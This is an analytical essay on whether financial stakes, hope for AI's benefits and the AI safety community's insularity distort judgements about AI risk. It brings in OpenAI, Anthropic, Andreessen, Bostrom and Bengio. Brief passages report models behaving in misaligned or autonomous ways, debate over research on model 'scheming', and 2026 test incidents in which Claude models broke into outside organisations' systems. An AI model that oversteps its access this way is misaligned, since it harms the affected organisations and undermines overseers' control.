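OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but its staff have sold some of theirs privately. In October 2025 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion worth, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A year later OpenAI was seeking new investment at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to The Paypers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. If so, the theory must explain his decisions by something other than OpenAI shares, such as status or power.

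Staff shareholdings may have helped Altman return to OpenAI after its board dismissed him in November 2023. The company's founders had given the directors no duty to make money for shareholders, in order to protect the board from commercial pressure. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned. TIME notes that the staff held valuable equity, and that Altman's dismissal seemed likely to wreck the company's valuation of more than $80 billion.

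The staff may have had reasons other than money. Many admired Altman, and the board had accused him of a lack of candour without giving details. Still, the episode shows that a board without a financial stake can lose to employees and investors who have one. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, later wrote that the rules companies set for themselves will be unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives".

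OpenAI's exit agreements are more direct evidence. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he expected his refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's shares and released most former staff from the agreement.

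The agreements could distort what the public heard without changing anyone's beliefs. If ten researchers leave a company because they are alarmed and nine sign, outsiders hear from only one and may take him for a crank. Friends and remaining colleagues also hear less. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to be free to warn people, though he thought this would cost him a large sum. His refusal is evidence against the crudest version of the theory, but the sum he expected to lose also suggests why such warnings are rare.

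### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. The lawsuit revealed years of private messages and notes. They are unusually good evidence about motives, because people wrote most of them without expecting the public to read them.

In notes from 2017, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, asked himself what it would take to make him a billionaire. He also worried that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. That September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk they feared he would end up with absolute control over artificial general intelligence, and asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk had wanted a majority of the shares in a planned for-profit company,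 and a few months later he supported attaching OpenAI to Tesla.

These exhibits show that at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth when OpenAI was still a small research group, but not that the prospect of wealth changed his view of AI's dangers. OpenAI's leaders also had a practical reason to want a for-profit company, since they expected to need billions of dollars for computers and doubted that donors would give that much. OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers took Brockman's words out of context, and Musk owns a competing AI company.

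In the companies' favor, the same messages suggest that Brockman and Sutskever sincerely feared an AI dictatorship, whatever else they wanted. They expressed this fear in private, at a time when they had no product to advertise.

### The pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. The company promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

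Critics say their theory predicts this. The promise constrained Anthropic little in 2023, when its models were far from the most serious thresholds. By early 2026, the company might have lost its place among the leaders if it had paused. It raised $30 billion from investors in the same month it dropped the promise.

Anthropic replied that circumstances had changed. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that governments had done less to regulate AI than it had hoped.

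However, Anthropic was already racing OpenAI in 2023 and could easily have foreseen that a pause would help its competitors. On the other hand, Anthropic had already written in a 2024 edition of the policy that it might relax its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of capability without them, so it did not invent the argument in 2026 to justify its plans. It also announced the change, when it could have left the promise in place and quietly reinterpreted it to avoid keeping it.

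Both explanations predict that Anthropic would drop the promise, so its doing so can't settle which is right. Its response to a strict pause that also bound its competitors might. Anthropic should accept such a pause if competition is the real reason, but find a new objection if money is. Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which fits the company's explanation, but no agreement that would test him exists yet.

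His own statements leave some doubt about what Anthropic would do alone. On the day of the listing he said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. He did not make this conditional on what competitors did. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read blogger on AI safety, concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own and will slow down only if the whole industry does (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

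### Investors, suppliers and election money

People who sell to AI companies or invest in them often dismiss the danger more firmly than the companies do. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Nvidia profits when any AI company trains a larger model, and it has also invested in Anthropic. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in many AI start-ups, wrote in 2023 that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity was a "category error", because a machine is not alive and does not want anything.

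This pattern fits the theory, but cause and effect may run the other way. People who think AI is safe and valuable are more likely to invest in it. Andreessen could have held his view of machines before he bought the shares. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to see how people's beliefs change after they acquire a stake.

The industry has also spent heavily on the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. It began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and its main backers included Andreessen's firm and Brockman. It wants one set of national rules instead of separate state laws, and it opposes candidates it thinks would slow the industry down. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group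 that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

Campaign spending did not always succeed. In the Illinois primaries in March, committees linked to Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won her Democratic primary, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his. In North Carolina the same month, a committee linked to Public First Action supported Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who narrowly beat a challenger. Many of the advertisements were about subjects other than AI, so these results are weak evidence of what voters think of it.

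Brockman and Anthropic's leaders all have fortunes that depend on selling AI, yet they paid for opposing campaigns. Their financial interests therefore can't by themselves explain their beliefs about regulation. Critics such as Sacks would answer that Anthropic expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself, but that is a different theory, in which money leads a company to exaggerate the danger rather than understate it.

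### Whether the companies warn too much for the theory

Few companies have tried to sell shares with warnings like those in Anthropic's prospectus, which would be hard to explain if wealth simply made people deny danger. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the first risk listed is that the company's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic also tells investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that the damage from a catastrophic accident might be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

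A prospectus, however, is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. American law lets shareholders sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so lawyers include every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's prospectus lists 88. A warning on page 30 helps protect the company from such lawsuits and may do it little harm.

The prospectus's treatment of its warnings is more revealing. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would have to give up for safety. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports on a passage about using AI to build better AI. Anthropic admits there that this could be a considerable safety risk, then says it believes its investments in safety will let it manage the risk and use Claude much more. The critics' theory predicts that a company will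 concede the danger and conclude that it can safely continue, as Anthropic does here.

An honest company with good safety research might write the same words. If critics count both denials and warnings as signs of bias, nothing the company writes could count against their theory, so they need to name some other evidence that would. A large and lasting sacrifice of revenue for safety while competitors carried on would be strong evidence against it. The short pauses in some training that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 are some evidence too, but they were too brief to show how either company would behave if safety threatened its survival.

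### Whether mission structures can resist the pressure

Anthropic's defenders also point to its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

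This answers part of the argument, because people without shares choose most of the directors, and shareholders would find it hard to sue the board for putting safety before profit. But Brian Israel, then Anthropic's chief lawyer, told TIME in 2024 that the structure gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue if the board neglected its mission.

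Anthropic's seven founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, NPR reports. Tallarita warns that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The people with the most money at stake could therefore remove the safeguard, although a single founder could block them. OpenAI's directors had no such protection in 2023, and no comparable crisis has yet tested Anthropic's version.

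Even a trust that nobody could dissolve would have limited power. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, points out that the trustees do not make day-to-day decisions. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks that the company's need for money will be the real constraint on its good intentions. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes both from an article in The Verge.

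Anthropic's contracts support Lipton's point. According to Mint, the company has agreed to spend about $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Its directors could legally order a long pause, but they would have to find another way to pay for the computers.

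## The case that attachment to progress leads optimists to discount risk

People can want AI to succeed without having a financial stake in it. Some hope it will cure an illness or lengthen their lives, and some have spent decades building it. Critics argue that these attachments make it hard to accept that AI could be dangerous. Optimists reply that their hope is reasonable, and that people who warn about AI forget how many will die if its benefits are delayed.

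### The cost of waiting

Marc Andreessen's firm profits when AI companies grow, but his argument would be just as strong if it came from someone with no investments. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claims that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He points to past successes such as the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, which reduced hunger. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the value they create. If that holds for AI, most of the benefit will go to people who never invested in it. Andreessen concludes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder".

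Some historical cases support Andreessen. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They resumed the work under safety rules, and no epidemic followed. By 1982 people with diabetes could inject human insulin made by engineered bacteria. Andreessen's own main example is nuclear power, where he blames excessive caution for the plants that Western countries never built. Air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have.

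However, a list of feared technologies that turned out well leaves out welcome ones that turned out badly. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, saved lives by delaying approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more evidence that it was safe. Doctors in other countries were already prescribing it to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severe defects. Such a list is even less informative about extinction, since it could never include a technology that killed everybody.

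### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher of existential risk, illustrates the harm of waiting by noting that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He thinks comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette is misleading, because a person who declines to play is safe.

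His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never building it. He assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes medicine will hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If x is the probability that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

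Governments and companies can also delay launching AI while researchers make it safer, so Bostrom works out how long a delay would be worthwhile. In his basic model, 2.5 per cent of people die in each year before the launch. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 5 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, so more people would die during the wait than it could be expected to save, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year of waiting lowers it by 5 points, and the best wait is about nine years, after which the risk would still be about 19 per cent.

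The model's constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The higher rate produces the right average lifespan, but it assumes that many people who would really live for decades will die soon. The difference matters most when the risk is moderate. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best wait of about eight months at the higher death rate and about eleven years at the lower one.

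In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once developers have a system ready to deploy. He expects safety research to advance fastest then, because researchers can test the real system. He advises moving quickly towards that point and being prepared to slow down there. He adds that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

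Bostrom's most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive now count. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who gives those generations weight. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote it as a general case for acceleration, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. A commenter who appears to be Bostrom conceded that he would not defend the paper's moral stance as the correct one, but said it was worth studying as part of a broader view. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

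To show that optimists are biased, critics need to show that hope for a cure lowers their estimate of the risk from AI, because willingness to accept more risk is not in itself bias. In the surgery comparison, a patient who will soon die without an operation can reasonably accept a dangerous one, but her desperation is no reason to believe that it is safer than it is. Similarly, a person with a fatal illness may rationally accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would. Bostrom's argument concerns how much risk to accept, and he runs his models on a wide range of risks without defending any of them as the true one.

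### Bengio's account of looking away

The neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio has described how attachment affected his judgement. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled reading an early copy of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument and thought it deserved some attention, but he kept feeling good about his research while "looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

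Some of Bengio's reasons for discounting the risk were unemotional. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were not capable enough to threaten anyone. He also thought it would be hard to design safeguards for machines nobody yet knew how to build. But he believes self-image also played a part. Researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, he writes, and it is painful to think that their work might be greatly destructive, so they look for comfort in reassuring arguments.

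When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. An attached person would do this, but so might a careful scientist. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. He had spent over two years trying to give neural networks more deliberate reasoning, which he considered the main thing they lacked, and he now thought they might soon have it. He changed his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared the experience to thinking you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

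Bengio's admission is good evidence that attachment can divert a leading scientist's attention from a risk, because he gains little by making it. It is weaker evidence that attachment explains his earlier views. People who change their minds often remember their old views as less reasonable than they were, and someone who expects human-level AI in a century can work on other things without being in denial. Bengio also had as much invested in his career in 2023 as in 2019, and his attachment did not stop new evidence from changing his mind.

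Attachment to a career also doesn't explain why researchers disagree. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, and all three had built their reputations on the technology. After ChatGPT was released, Bengio and Hinton began to warn of catastrophe, while LeCun continued to dismiss such fears. LeCun may be more attached to his work than the others, but he also disagrees with them on technical grounds, because he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. A critic who attributes his view to pride would still have to answer that argument.

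### How Andreessen describes his critics

Parts of the manifesto meet Nguyen's test for an echo chamber, because they give readers reasons to distrust people who disagree. Andreessen opens by saying "we are being lied to". He later writes, "We have enemies", and describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He says these enemies are bad ideas and "not bad people", but he then describes people who hold the ideas as "captured" and says they suffer from resentment, bitterness and rage. He also calls academic experts "delusional" and accuses declining institutions of trying to justify their funding.

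Andreessen had tried to rebut the arguments about risk a few months before the manifesto, but he says little about them in it. He doesn't explain why anyone thinks a superhuman AI might escape control, and he offers little in reply beyond the belief that humans "will always be the masters of technology". Readers who knew the subject only from this essay would therefore have a reason to distrust people who worry about AI before hearing what worries them. If a critic then responded angrily to being called resentful, those readers could take the anger as confirmation of resentment.

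Other passages suggest more openness. Andreessen praises free inquiry and invites the people he criticises to become allies. Instead of references, he lists "patron saints" whose work he says will turn readers into techno-optimists. A few of them are odd choices for a closed community, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons for years.

Some people who share Andreessen's hopes rejected his treatment of critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies and calls himself a techno-optimist, replied in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimism means working on the risks and "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have made a powerful case about the risks of slowing innovation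 if he had left out the list of enemies. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen permanently blocked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on Twitter after Patel published counterarguments. People block critics for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that he was avoiding the arguments.

In this combative essay, an influential optimist encouraged distrust of outsiders, though a single essay can't show that a whole community shares it. His firm still promotes the essay, and in January 2026 it reposted a discussion from 2023, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

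### Whether forecasters expect AI just in time

If hope distorts beliefs about AI, the effect might show in the dates people predict. Someone who wants technology to save them from death has a reason to expect that technology within their lifetime. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers. She plotted each person's predicted date against the year they would turn 70, and the dates matched.

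Maes did not keep her data, so the writer Kevin Kelly, who is also on Andreessen's list of patron saints, made a new collection of predictions for *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). They concerned the "singularity", the moment when superhuman AI transforms the world. About half of the forecasters expected it within their own lifetimes, which Kelly assumed would last 100 years. He proposed a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. This pattern is much looser than the one Maes described, in which people expected rescue just before they would otherwise die.

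Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the tighter version with a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, they could estimate the year the forecaster would die, and they compared it with the predicted date. If Maes's pattern held, most of the differences would be close to zero, but only 12 of the 55 predictions (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that the evidence did not support the law, although they did not calculate how many predictions would fall in that range by chance.

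AI Impacts' later analysis, *The Maes-Garreau Law*, supports them. It compares forecasters' ages with how far away they thought human-level AI was. If people expected AI towards the end of their lives, a 70-year-old would predict a much shorter wait than a 30-year-old, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, almost zero.

Armstrong and Sotala also made an error in comparing experts with non-experts, whose predictions they reported as similar. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistaken a column recording how each forecaster reached a prediction for a record of who was an expert. Their test of lifespans did not depend on that column. Armstrong supplied a new breakdown for Grace's article, based on very small samples. In it, 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence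 put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers. Hope may have led the first group to predict earlier dates, but people who already expect such machines soon are also more likely to choose to work on them.

These results are evidence against the idea that forecasters choose dates to suit their own lifespans. They are much weaker evidence on whether optimists underestimate danger, since a person could predict the date of human-level AI without bias and still be too confident that it will be safe. AI Impacts also points out that human-level AI would not directly save anyone's life, so the law might still hold for mind copying, where Maes first noticed the pattern. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. A strong link would be a sign of wishful thinking, although people could have other reasons for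 holding both beliefs.

### Hope and fear in the same person

Fear can also distort judgement. Bengio wrote that his grandchild, then 20 months old, was very present in his thoughts, and that some days he wished he could brush the danger aside. A frightened grandfather might look harder for threats than for reassurance. Bengio accepts this, and asks people on both sides of the debate, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He also seems to want to be wrong, writing in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Someone who reaches a conclusion he dislikes is less likely to be thinking wishfully, although fear can still lead him to exaggerate.

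Optimists' hope can also rest on evidence. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and AI systems can already predict the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists study diseases and design drugs. Someone who expects more powerful AI to speed up medicine is extrapolating from a real trend, perhaps too far, but a critic would need to show where the reasoning fails.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who trained as a biophysicist before he led Anthropic, gives reasons for his strong hopes for AI. He describes how it might defeat most diseases, relieve mental illness and lift poor countries out of poverty. He also describes what would slow this progress, such as the fixed time that experiments on living things take and the need for human volunteers in clinical trials. Bostrom cites the essay when he discusses what superintelligence could do for medicine.

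Amodei has a personal reason to care about how fast progress comes. He has said in an interview that his father died of an illness that became much more treatable only a few years later. Yet he has not concluded that AI is safe. He says in the essay that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. He describes a future in which everything goes right but does not claim that it will. He says he usually talks about risks because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas deliberate effort can change how likely a disaster is.

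Amodei's example shows that a person can have great hopes for AI without denying the danger, but those hopes may still affect his judgement. Someone who longs for cures might admit that the risk is serious and still be too ready to believe that his own company can manage it. Häggström thinks a more recent paper by Amodei, like Bostrom's, argues for accelerating AI. Häggström has an obvious stake too, since he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

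## The case that the AI safety community is closed to outsiders

Yoshua Bengio began to fear AI only after decades as a scientist. Many younger people in AI safety joined the field at about the time they first heard about the danger, often through the friends who told them about it. Critics say a community that recruits this way comes to share conclusions that few members have tested, and stops listening to people who doubt them.

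### How newcomers learn the field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group because she cares about the ethics of technology. The group reads books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that surpass humans. She moves on to online forums, then to a job building language models. She notices only later that the community which guided her choices also shapes how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

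Drawing on the sociology of science, Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety now form one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyse how online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain this community. They expect it to keep its influence because its members work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations.

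The study describes only this community in detail and not others, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present harms, so it can't show that AI safety passes on beliefs more strongly than other fields do. Medical students, for example, also absorb their teachers' opinions. But each of the four activities could plausibly teach beliefs along with skills.

A student who asks a careers adviser how to do the most good may get help with applications and a ranking of the world's problems that puts AI near the top. On LessWrong, readers vote posts up or down, and votes from members with high scores count for more. This rewards clear writing and makes nonsense less visible, but it also gives more influence to people whose opinions other members already like. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that some newcomers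 find the arguments confusing and leave believing the conclusions anyway.

People who learn forecasting learn to state their beliefs as probabilities and check them later, but they can also pick up assumptions from the models they use. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that estimated when developers could afford to train an AI able to transform the economy. She based the estimate partly on comparisons with the computing power of the human brain. Readers could replace her numbers with their own, but anyone who used her model accepted that computing power was the main thing to predict.

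New researchers usually learn to write papers from a mentor, who suggests both the question and the terms for describing the results. If a model disobeys an instruction, the result sounds more alarming when researchers call it "scheming" (secretly pursuing its own goals) than when they call it an error. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared work on scheming to the ape-language research of the 1970s, when scientists who hoped that chimpanzees could talk interpreted gestures as sentences, though trainers had often prompted them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes their warning that worried researchers may "over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", and that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of these papers.

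Over-reading is a less convincing explanation for the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. People still disagree about the cause. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then retreated from that letter, according to a list of complaints that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

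Prize competitions invite new arguments, but entrants must persuade the judges to win. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Entrants could argue for different estimates, but the judges would have had difficulty scoring an essay that argued such estimates are meaningless. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed before the fund could award the prizes.

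### Criticism from inside

Some of the sharpest complaints come from people who work on AI safety, and many of these complaints are about publishing. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Transformer reports that authors can join only after winning "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment isn't enough. An outsider with an important objection must therefore impress the people she disagrees with before she can post it there.

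Academic journals also let insiders judge newcomers, but an editor can send a paper to reviewers in a neighbouring field, who may not share its assumptions and can criticise it anonymously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Others said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

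The best defence for AI safety researchers who avoid conferences is that conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Machine learning researchers in all areas now post papers online before peer review, so AI safety is not unusual in this. But researchers who avoid conferences also miss people who could correct them. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, keep reinventing existing methods.

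The community also relies heavily on the judgment of a few respected people. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who has vetted applicants for his own team, said it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". Hiring acquaintances saves time, but it also makes new recruits likely to resemble earlier ones.

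Private vocabulary can exclude even people who understand every word. Safety researchers often ask each other, "What's your threat model?", and expect a story about how an AI takes over. In a debate, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, asked the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor for his story of how the future would unfold. Kapoor expects AI to change society gradually, like earlier technologies. He and his colleague Arvind Narayanan later wrote that this kind of scenario forecasting makes sense only within the other side's worldview. A safety researcher might conclude that Kapoor had no answer, even though he thinks the question itself was wrong.

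Agreement may also be an unwritten condition of belonging. Transformer describes researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area who live with, date and socialise online almost exclusively with each other. A member who stops believing that AI is dangerous may have little left to discuss with the others. Even if her employer and housemates would treat her kindly, she can foresee the awkwardness, which gives her a reason to keep her doubts to herself.

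### How one estimate becomes many

Nobody has time to check every argument, so members of any field defer to each other. A biologist who works on pandemics may reasonably take her view of AI from a friend who studies it. Deference misleads people when they lose track of whose view they are repeating.

Suppose a respected researcher spends a year studying AI risk and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Nine colleagues read her report and, because they know she is careful, adopt roughly her figure without repeating the work. A newcomer asks all ten and hears about 20 per cent each time. He thinks he has heard ten separate expert judgements, but any mistake in the report affects them all. He then writes an article that cites three of the colleagues. The researcher reads it, sees that her peers agree with her, and becomes more confident. Everyone has acted honestly, but nobody has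 added any evidence since her report.

Many members know about this problem, and some give two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that takes account of what others think. This helps only if they can separate the two, and someone who has spent two years among believers may no longer know which of his opinions he would have reached alone. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* also considers the argument that people can do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters. That may be true of an engineer who builds a testing tool, but her worry about extinction is then not additional evidence that the risk is real.

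People are more tempted to defer to senior colleagues. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team there, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more concerned about extinction, as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported. They may be more concerned because they know more. But most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, so some of its senior staff may be more worried because they already were when they joined. A junior colleague can't easily tell which explanation is right, and may adopt their level of concern either way.

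### The wish to help avert extinction

Someone who works in AI safety may believe that she is helping to save everyone alive and everyone who could be born later. If the danger from AI turned out to be imaginary, years of her work would have achieved little, and she would have given up a better-paid career for nothing. She therefore has an emotional stake in the danger being real.

The size of the danger can also make voicing doubt seem irresponsible. A researcher who finds a mistake in a popular argument for AI risk might worry that pointing it out publicly will encourage governments to relax. If she thinks extinction is possible, she may decide that correcting the record isn't worth even a small chance of weakening their precautions. If several researchers reason this way, each will know of one weak argument and assume that the others are sound.

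But she also has a strong reason to hope she is wrong, because otherwise she and her family may die. Her sense of purpose does not require a high estimate of the risk either. If new evidence cut her estimate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, she could still think the work was among the most important in the world. This makes good news easier for her to accept, but it also means that good news may not change what she does, so outsiders may wrongly think she has ignored it.

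### Whether the community had a choice, and whether it rewards dissent

Defenders say AI safety developed outside universities because universities didn't want it, so researchers who couldn't get published or hired there had to build their own forums and find their own funders. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

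This explains how the separation began better than why it continues. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, received about 20 times as many applications as it had three years earlier. Universities still have too few computers to train the largest models and often lack access to the companies' newest models, but a researcher can send a paper to a sceptical reviewer without either.

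Defenders also point out that readers on the community's forums reward criticism. One popular post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, accused the company of playing down its ties to effective altruism. It received a score of 283 and 88 comments. Similarly, Transformer published its article on insularity although its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is the largest donor in the field.

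Members also criticise the belief that brought them together, which is harder than criticising a company or a hiring habit. In its 2023 essay contest, Open Philanthropy gave one of the two top prizes to an essay which argued, from interest rates, that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who attacked a common argument that an AI's abilities could suddenly outgrow its good behaviour. In 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay on LessWrong claiming that another standard argument for catastrophe provides no evidence at all. However, these critics were fluent in the community's language, so their success doesn't show that an outsider would get the same hearing.

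Belrose was also one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research group FAR.AI published in 2024. The interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how it could cause a catastrophe, and what mistakes the community had made.

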